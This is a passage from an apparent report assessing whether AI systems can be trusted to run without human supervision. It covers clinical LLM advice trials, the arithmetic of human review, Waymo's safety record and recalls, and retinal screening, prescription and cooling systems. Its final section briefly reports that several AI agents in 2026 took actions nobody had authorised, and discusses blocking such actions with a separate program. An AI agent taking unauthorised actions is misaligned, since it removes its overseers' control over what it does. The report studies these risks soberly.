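Supporters of the tool can reasonably argue that the trial was too small to detect the benefit of better decisions. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large fall in diagnostic errors may prevent few treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues report estimates that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. An effect was easier to detect in the CONCERN trial, described earlier, because hospital inpatients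 die far more often than clinic patients.

A sceptic can reply that the experts judged only the written notes. A language model is very good at making a note look thorough, and a reviewer who never met the patient can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed to separate these explanations. It is a working paper and has not yet been peer reviewed. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. An error in the record system spoiled the blinding at first, so these comparisons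 use only the last 491 patients. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their proposed prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They would not have detected significantly more cases of the three conditions.

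This is good evidence that grades for written notes can overstate the value of advice. It is weaker evidence about the Kenyan tool, because the Nigerian health workers had less training and said that outside the study they would have referred 77 per cent of the patients to a physician. The on-site physicians could also be wrong, although the laboratory results support the same conclusion.

A newer model could help but probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, and today's models are much more capable. In Nigeria, the model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, so better suggestions could make a real difference. But even when the researchers supplied the symptoms the physician had recorded, the feedback closed only a small part of the gap. In Kenya, clinicians often didn't follow the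 urgent advice, although experts considered most of it sound.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers, and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive into an object.

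People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent of them did. Half of the physicians had access to correct suggestions, while the other half had access to suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower.

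In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from real clinics using a 2024 version of the Penda tool. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. Clinicians therefore kept out about 42 per cent of the harmful advice, but this figure may overstate how well they caught it. They changed nothing in 62 per cent of all encounters, so some of the harmful advice probably stayed out of the record simply because clinicians were not acting on the tool's recommendations.

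In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They chose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

People also reject good advice. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe in 918 of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice the experts had rated safe, since only 82 of the 1,000 alerts lacked that rating.

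Clinic staff need a better way to tell the tool's good advice from its harmful advice. Telling them to trust the tool more would lead them to accept more of the harmful advice, while telling them to trust it less would lead them to ignore more of the good advice.

Sokol and colleagues describe two habits that make this harder for doctors: anchoring, or sticking to a first impression, and premature closure, or settling on an answer before considering the evidence. A tool that opens with a finished diagnosis can encourage both.

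### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a person reviews every output. The reviewer corrects 70 per cent of the errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 140 of them and leaves 60, but also introduces errors into 98 of the 9,800 correct outputs. The result is 158 wrong outputs, or 1.58 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the AI alone.

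Now suppose the reviewer is tired and catches only 30 per cent of the errors. The reviewer corrects 60, leaves 140 and still spoils 98 correct outputs. That makes 238 wrong outputs, or 2.38 per cent, which is more than the hospital would have had without the review.

In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly changes a share w of the correct outputs, the final error rate is:

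e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces errors only if c is greater than w × (1 − e) / e. The table gives the results for three AI systems when w is 1 per cent.

| AI alone | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 30% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | 3.9% wrong | 7.9% wrong | 9% |
| 2% wrong | 1.58% wrong | 2.38% wrong | 49% |
| 1% wrong | 1.29% wrong | 1.69% wrong | 99% |

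The reviewer's task becomes harder as the AI improves. Once the AI errs in fewer than about 1 per cent of cases, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good, unless the reviewer also makes fewer wrong changes. (This is one argument for the few diagnostic systems that already act alone.)

The Kenyan clinicians caught 42 per cent of harmful advice, which would be too little for the AI that errs in 2 per cent of cases. But the Kenyan tool gave harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of encounters. At that error rate, a reviewer who wrongly changed 1 per cent of the good advice would need to catch only 12 per cent of the harmful advice to break even.

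The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which can be misleading. If each error the tired reviewer misses does ten times as much harm as each one the reviewer introduces, the harm in 10,000 cases is 140 × 10 + 98 = 1,498 units, compared with 2,000 for the AI alone. Review then reduces the total harm even though it increases the number of errors. A hospital that doesn't trust the AI to act alone should also compare the team with its staff working unaided. If the staff would get 5 per cent of cases wrong, the team's 2.38 per cent is a large improvement.

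### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it, then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The person is left with whatever the engineers couldn't automate, which is often the hardest part. People are also bad at monitoring, because they can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. And because the machine does the routine work, the person gets little of the practice needed to take over. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

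A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provides some evidence for this in medicine. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible polyps on the video. The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, before and after it arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

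The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. A more convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test both groups without it.

AI advice may also teach the people who use it. At Penda, the share of AI-group visits that started with a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent during the 2025 study. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid the mistakes, but clinicians may also have been learning what to write to avoid alerts. The same test, switching the tool off and checking the quality of care, would help to show which.

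### Too many alerts and too little time

If a tool raises too many alerts, people stop reading them. Penda found this out in early tests, when clinicians kept getting red alerts for leaving out parts of the patient's history. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have taken too much extra work, so Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts. For a while, a technical fault also meant that dismissing one red alert could trigger another.

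The timing of the advice also matters. Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check earlier, but the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds.

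Even good reviewers can't check everything if advice arrives too quickly. Suppose a control room receives 40 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes four minutes. One operator can check only 15 an hour. If the operator checks those 15 as well as the good reviewer above and accepts the other 25 unchecked, 1.84 per cent of all outputs will be wrong. If the operator glances at all 40 and performs like the tired reviewer, 2.38 per cent will be wrong.

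So it can be safer to check fewer cases properly. But nobody decides on the 25 recommendations that go through unchecked, so they are no longer advice. The control room is running most of its system unsupervised and should rate it as unsupervised.

### What improves supervision

More time helps only if reviewers also have independent information to check the advice against. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary of a patient will probably find that it agrees with the AI's diagnosis, but one who has examined the patient may notice a symptom that the AI was never told about. Grid operators can check a proposed switching plan by running it through a separate network simulation.

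Reviewers could also get a second opinion from other models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal that combined accuracy ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

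This result is promising, but it comes from a preprint that used fictional cases. The group saw both aids together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves, and other models may be better at spotting planted errors than mistakes they would also have made.

Asking people to write down their own answer before they see the AI's is a sensible way to limit anchoring, but it isn't enough. The health workers in Nigeria did this and still could hardly tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones.

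**Authority.** Reviewers need permission to reject advice without justifying themselves every time. A legal duty to keep a person in charge doesn't guarantee that permission. The Straits Times article cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Incentives can weaken clinicians' authority to reject an AI tool's advice. During the 2025 study, Penda tracked how often clinicians finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Clinicians began to act on more alerts, and the tool's effect on errors grew. But the measure treats rightly rejecting bad advice the same as ignoring good advice. In the later trial, experts judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A fairer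 measure would leave out alerts that an independent reviewer considers wrong.

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time to keep their skills. Hospitals could similarly have doctors do some procedures without AI. Recording the results would also reveal any loss of skill early.

**Measured detection rates.** An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. To estimate a catch rate of about 70 per cent to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 81 planted errors, by the formula used earlier for forecasts. At a realistic rate of 2 per cent, reviewers would have to check about 4,000 cases. Planting errors more often would be faster, but reviewers would be more alert than usual, so the result would overstate their normal catch rate. In medicine, the organisation must also use simulated patients or make sure someone removes each planted error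 before it can affect care. It should also count how often reviewers wrongly change correct outputs, since these mistakes affect whether the review is worth having.

### Options for grid operators

GridOptions, the tool in the Dutch transmission control room, offers operators several plans to choose from. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that it judges plans against more than one goal and finds them with quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for several good solutions that differ from one another.

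Suppose a power line will be overloaded at five o'clock tomorrow. One plan might relieve it slightly by changing connections at one substation. Another might relieve it much more but need changes at three substations and leave less spare capacity if something else fails. An operator who knows that a crew will be working at one of those three substations can rule out the second plan.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this design to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because operators have to weigh the evidence for each option instead of accepting or rejecting a single answer. This is plausible, and operators also have hours to think, far longer than clinicians get. But operators could still fall into the habit of choosing whichever plan is at the top of the screen, and the same forecast error could affect every plan.

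The tool's use in a working control room doesn't show whether operators make better choices with it. The grid company could test this without risk to the network by having operators, on some days, write down their own plan before they see the options. Engineers would then simulate both that plan and the operators' final choice under the conditions that occurred, and compare the remaining overloads, the cost and the number of switching actions. They could also count how often operators rejected a plan that the simulation later showed to be unsafe.

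### Ratings

The language model in primary care is the hardest case to judge. The evidence supports using it only where somebody keeps checking what it recommends and what clinicians do with it. Its benefit to patients is unproven, clinicians have let harmful advice through before, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their 2026 trial was not large enough to detect rare harms. Someone could still argue for "ready", because the trial found no serious harm caused by the tool, and the model cost only about four cents per patient, less than the savings on antibiotics.

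| Advice | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, with AI scores and highlighted areas | Ready | Programmes that already use two readers, with the software and reading rules from the Swedish trial; a radiologist reads every scan |
| Language-model checks on a clinician's plan in primary care | Moderately ready | Clinicians can reject the advice; the clinic audits alerts and tracks how much harmful advice reaches the record |
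| Language-model advice to health workers in place of a physician's review | Not ready | Trials only |
| Plans for relieving overloaded power lines, up to a day ahead | Moderately ready | Operators have time to check each plan in a separate simulation and carry it out themselves; the company records their choices and the results |
| Any advice that arrives faster than people can check it | Not ready | The organisation must slow it down or rate it as unsupervised operation |

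## Where does AI already operate without a human supervisor?

AI already drives taxis, screens patients for diabetic eye disease and controls cooling equipment with nobody approving or watching each action. These systems show that AI can be ready to operate unsupervised. But each does a narrow job under particular conditions, and its record there is little evidence of how it would perform under others. The best-tested driverless taxis have an excellent record on city streets, yet California barred them from its freeways in November 2026.

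| System | Action it takes | Operating conditions | Fallback | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis | Drive passengers from door to door | Mapped areas of certain US cities | Stop, or ask remote staff for help | Answer the cars' questions and retrieve stranded cars |
| Retinal screening | Decides who needs to see an eye specialist | Adults with diabetes and no known eye disease from it | Asks for new photographs, or refers the patient | Take the photographs, examine referred patients and treat them |
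| Utah's prescription pilot | Designed to renew a prescription and send it to a pharmacy | 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed | Passes the case to a doctor | Review every recommendation in the first phase |
| Data-centre cooling | Adjusts cooling equipment every few minutes | One site, within fixed temperature limits | A conventional controller takes over | Set the limits and switch the AI off if necessary |

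### Driverless taxis on city streets

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US market for driverless taxis. Its cars operate at SAE level 4, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. (The totals in the first three rows below follow from the differences and percentages that it publishes.)

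| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis run. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, and left out freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to the human crash record where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human injury rate because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported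 to the police.

Most of the reduction remains without this last adjustment. The human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56. Waymo's rate is 0.67, so the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Other differences are harder to remove. The mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

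**Statistical certainty.** The overall reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles are consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine over that distance, which is still 85 per cent below the human figure. The evidence from single cities can be much weaker. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and an equally dangerous fleet would have none about 15 per cent of the time. The difference is also not statistically significant for head-on crashes that set off an airbag, of which Waymo had 9 and human drivers would have had 13.

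There is also too little evidence to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need to show that it matches the national human rate. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him and drove away. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths that the driver did not cause.

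### What independent researchers dispute

Waymo ran this comparison itself, although journals have peer reviewed its methods and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, based on 64 driverless crashes.

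The advantage was much smaller in some places. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures could be right, since IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt and studied an earlier period. Together they suggest that the cars there are much better at avoiding injuries than at avoiding minor crashes.

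Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says no public data exist for one.

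Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than those for people driving new cars with modern safety features, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

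Empty taxis also explain part of Waymo's advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars in the crashes studied had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of driverless crashes and 66 per cent of human-driven ones, and empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. This weakens the injury comparison, but it can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being hurt, fell by the same 82 per cent.

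Jang also found that driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended another vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a similar pattern in Waymo's reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the taxi. When the taxi did contribute to a crash, it had usually been too cautious or stopped in a bad place.

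The official comparison with human drivers counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it leaves out a crash that followed one of those stops. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The police data behind the human benchmark have the same gap, but human drivers probably stop in a live freeway lane much less often.

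All of these studies except Jang's, which compares types of crash but not their frequency, depend on Waymo's mileage data. Other US operators must report crashes but don't publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Recalls and the freeway ban

Self-driving cars with a low average crash rate can still have serious problems in particular situations. The school district in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025 and issued a recall in December. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that a year later NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had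 received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is separately investigating a collision in January with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

Flooding caused another recall. In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi slowed but didn't stop at a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions that day and recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In May, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

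Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The company opened freeway service in November 2025, paused it the following May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Three taxis then entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere else, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

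The November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but three Waymo cars made the same mistake at one closure, which suggests a shared fault. That fault could endanger a road crew every time the cars meet a similar layout. Waymo's crash record doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways.

The recalls also affect how far regulators should trust a promised fix. Because Waymo owns its fleet, it can update every car within days instead of waiting for thousands of owners to visit a garage, but an update that doesn't work leaves every car with the fault. On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy for that one. Given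 how its earlier fix turned out, regulators should ask for test results before they accept the next.

### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo employs remote staff who answer queries its taxis send in ambiguous situations. The staff don't watch every trip or approve every manoeuvre, so the taxis count as unsupervised. But their answers affect safety. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes a case in January 2026 in which a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

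A power cut overwhelmed this arrangement in December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out a large part of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some had to wait in the road for an answer. Head Topics reports that stalled taxis delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person. Waymo shut down the service.

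The queue for remote help can grow quickly even when the cars send only a quarter more questions than the staff can handle. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day the cars send five a minute and none has to wait. In a blackout they send 25 a minute, and the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are stopped in the street, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

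More ordinary driving would not have revealed this weakness, because on ordinary days the cars need help one at a time. Waymo could test for it by simulating a blackout, an earthquake or a mobile network failure in which the whole fleet requests help within the same ten minutes. The city should also measure how long stopped cars block streets, since crash statistics don't include a taxi that holds up an ambulance.

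### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy. It makes the screening decision without a clinician interpreting the eye photographs. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but people often notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so doctors recommend regular screening.

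An assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The software checks whether the images are sharp and show the right part of the retina, and prompts the assistant to retake them if not. When the images are good enough, it reports either that it detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it didn't and the patient should return for screening in 12 months. If the assistant can't get usable photographs, the patient also goes to a specialist.

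In the pivotal trial, published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert centre that had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. Both rates met the targets the researchers had set in advance. The software gave a result for 96 per cent of patients.

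In a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, these rates mean 87 correct referrals, 13 missed cases and about 84 unnecessary referrals. Often the alternative to the AI test is no examination, so 13 missed cases are less alarming than they would be if the alternative were a specialist examining everyone. In a 2024 trial with 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22 per cent of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way had an examination within six months. But the software can only refer patients, not ensure that they see a specialist, and nine of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result never did.

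More recent evidence comes from a different system, developed by Google and used at 45 sites in southern India. Brant and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists regrade photographs from about 1 per cent of its patients. The software had detected 97 per cent of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96 per cent of the other patients. The study is valuable because it checks the system in routine use, years after the developers' own tests. However, the ophthalmologists couldn't grade 13 per cent of the photographs, and the accuracy figures exclude those patients. A clinic considering such a system should therefore ask how many of its patients would get no result.

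### Why general diagnosis is harder to rate

Retinal screening involves one question about one kind of image, and experts can agree on the answer well enough to score a system against it. By the formula used earlier for forecasts, estimating a detection rate of about 87 per cent to within five percentage points takes roughly 174 confirmed cases, and the pivotal trial had 198. Testing a system that diagnosed any of 1,000 conditions would take about 174,000 confirmed cases for the same precision on each, and many of the conditions are too rare for anyone to collect enough cases.

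General diagnosis also lacks an equivalent of the image-quality check, because software can't easily detect that a patient has forgotten to mention a symptom. Referral is a weaker safeguard too. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so a patient can wait a few weeks for a specialist, but someone with chest pain may need treatment within an hour.

The retinopathy test checks for only one disease. A specialist who examines the eye may also notice glaucoma or a tumour, so patients need to know that a negative result doesn't replace a full eye examination.

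### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Patients confirm that they are in the state, choose a previously prescribed drug and answer questions about their health. The software is designed to send renewals it finds appropriate straight to a pharmacy and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. The pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes injections, pain management drugs and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before the software handles that class alone, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

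Utah published results from the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They considered 31 per cent of the escalations unnecessary.

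So among 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a doctor wasn't yet willing to sign. Fewer patients than that would probably have been harmed, because a missing blood test often comes back normal once it is done. The agreement figure could also be too high, because the doctors judged each case from the information the software had gathered, and the Nigerian study showed how misleading notes alone can be.

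The pilot has so far tested decision support rather than unsupervised operation, because a doctor approved each renewal. Reviewing 250 renewals per class would also not be enough to reveal rare dangers. Even if doctors found no errors in all 250, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 1.2 per cent. Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases, but the company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions.

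Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash that may or may not come from the drug. Other critics worry that people with addictions could manipulate the software. Excluding certain drugs from the pilot largely addresses that worry, but not Aaron's concern about possible side effects.

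The state's best reply is that people are also harmed when they run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. To find out which harm is greater, Utah would need to compare patients' outcomes rather than measure how often the software agrees with doctors. It could randomly assign patients to the software or to the usual process and compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits.

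### Cooling a data centre

In 2018 Google described an AI system that directly controlled cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient settings that stayed within safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked these settings against limits the operators had set. If the AI was uncertain or lost its connection, conventional automatic control took over. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

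*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns from the results, which could overheat the servers in a working data centre. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing records instead. The software in this test first learned how a server room responds to changes in its air-cooling units, then used that knowledge to find settings that save energy. It controlled the units of a large commercial data centre in experiments totalling 2,000 hours. Cooling used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, and the room stayed within its safety limits throughout.

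The saving is well supported because the site can measure its electricity use continuously. The safety result is much weaker, because two thousand hours without a breach are compatible with a rate of one every 667 hours, or about one every four weeks. That rate may be acceptable in a room that warms up gradually and has a conventional controller ready to take over, but it would be far too high for a reactor.

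### Learned control and older automation

Protective relays have disconnected faulty power lines without human approval for about a century. The simplest kind opens a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a fixed limit. An engineer can work out its response to any current before installing it, and can test it just above and below the limit. Nobody can do this for a neural network with thousands of inputs, because its response to each combination of inputs is learned in training. The relays' long record of safe unsupervised operation therefore doesn't show that learned systems are safe.

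Fixed rules can also fail badly. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio disconnected a major line that had no fault, because heavy current and low voltage matched its settings for a fault. This helped set off a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Investigators could trace the error to a particular rule, and engineers could change that rule without altering the rest of the relay's behaviour. Retraining a learned controller to fix one error usually changes other parts of its behaviour too.

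Learned and fixed control work best together when the learned part looks for savings and the fixed part enforces the limits, as in the design of Google's cooling system. This design suited cooling because engineers can write the most important limit as a temperature. A complete rule for recognising a closed lane is much harder to write, because the closure may involve cones, a sign, a parked truck or a worker waving a flag.

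### What the successful systems share

Retinal screening and cooling control systems can hand over difficult cases with little disruption. A referral takes some of a specialist's time, and a return to conventional cooling uses some extra electricity. Stopping a driverless taxi is more dangerous, because a stationary car can block a road or cause a crash. A fallback is also useful only if something triggers it. The taxis that entered construction zones kept driving because their systems failed to detect that they needed to stop.

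These systems also leave time to correct many of their errors. If the software misses a patient's retinopathy, the patient has another test in a year, and an operator can respond if a room starts to warm. A driverless car doesn't leave that time, which is why it needed evidence from so many miles of driving. Very little of this evidence would help a power company decide whether to let learned software restore supply to a city, a task in which the effects of one wrong action could spread across a network within seconds.

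The taxi rating below is the most debatable. Someone who gives most weight to injuries could call the service ready on city streets, since its advantage in preventing them is large and independent researchers agree that it has one. The rating is "moderately ready" because the problems with floods, school buses and the power cut require specific restrictions, even when the average safety record is excellent.

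| System | Rating for unsupervised operation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxis on city streets | Moderately ready | Established service areas; no driving near floods; proof that each recall fix works; a tested plan for citywide emergencies |
| Waymo's taxis on freeways | Not ready | Tests with a specialist behind the wheel |
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | Ready | Adults within the approved group; working image-quality check; a specialist available for referrals |
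| General medical diagnosis | Not ready | Trials only |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Not ready | A doctor approves each renewal during the pilot |
| Data-centre cooling with learned control | Moderately ready | Fixed temperature limits; a separate conventional controller that takes over automatically |

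## Are general-purpose AI agents ready to run critical operations?

General-purpose AI agents are not ready to run critical operations by themselves. Some can complete simple studies of a power grid, but they fail on more complex ones, and in 2026 several agents took actions nobody had authorised. The best argument for using them anyway is that a separate program could block their dangerous actions, but this would stop only some kinds of error.

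### How agents differ from the systems already in service

The retinal screening software described earlier has only three possible outputs, so its developers could test it thoroughly on hundreds of patients. An agent instead receives a goal in ordinary language, such as "find out where this data centre could connect to the grid", and works out the steps as it goes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes the usual loop, in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, runs a tool, adds the result to its memory, and starts again.

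This makes its behaviour very hard to list in advance. One grid agent discussed below has 21 tools for running simulations. If it could choose any of them at each of ten steps, it would have about 17 trillion possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Testers can't know beforehand which sequences it will choose, although most would be pointless and a good agent would rarely choose them.

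An agent could also cause a wider range of harm than a cooling controller. The controller can only change the settings of its cooling equipment, so engineers can work out the worst thing it could do. For an agent, the worst case depends on every file, account and machine it can reach.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance that it gets every step right is:

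0.99^100 = 0.37

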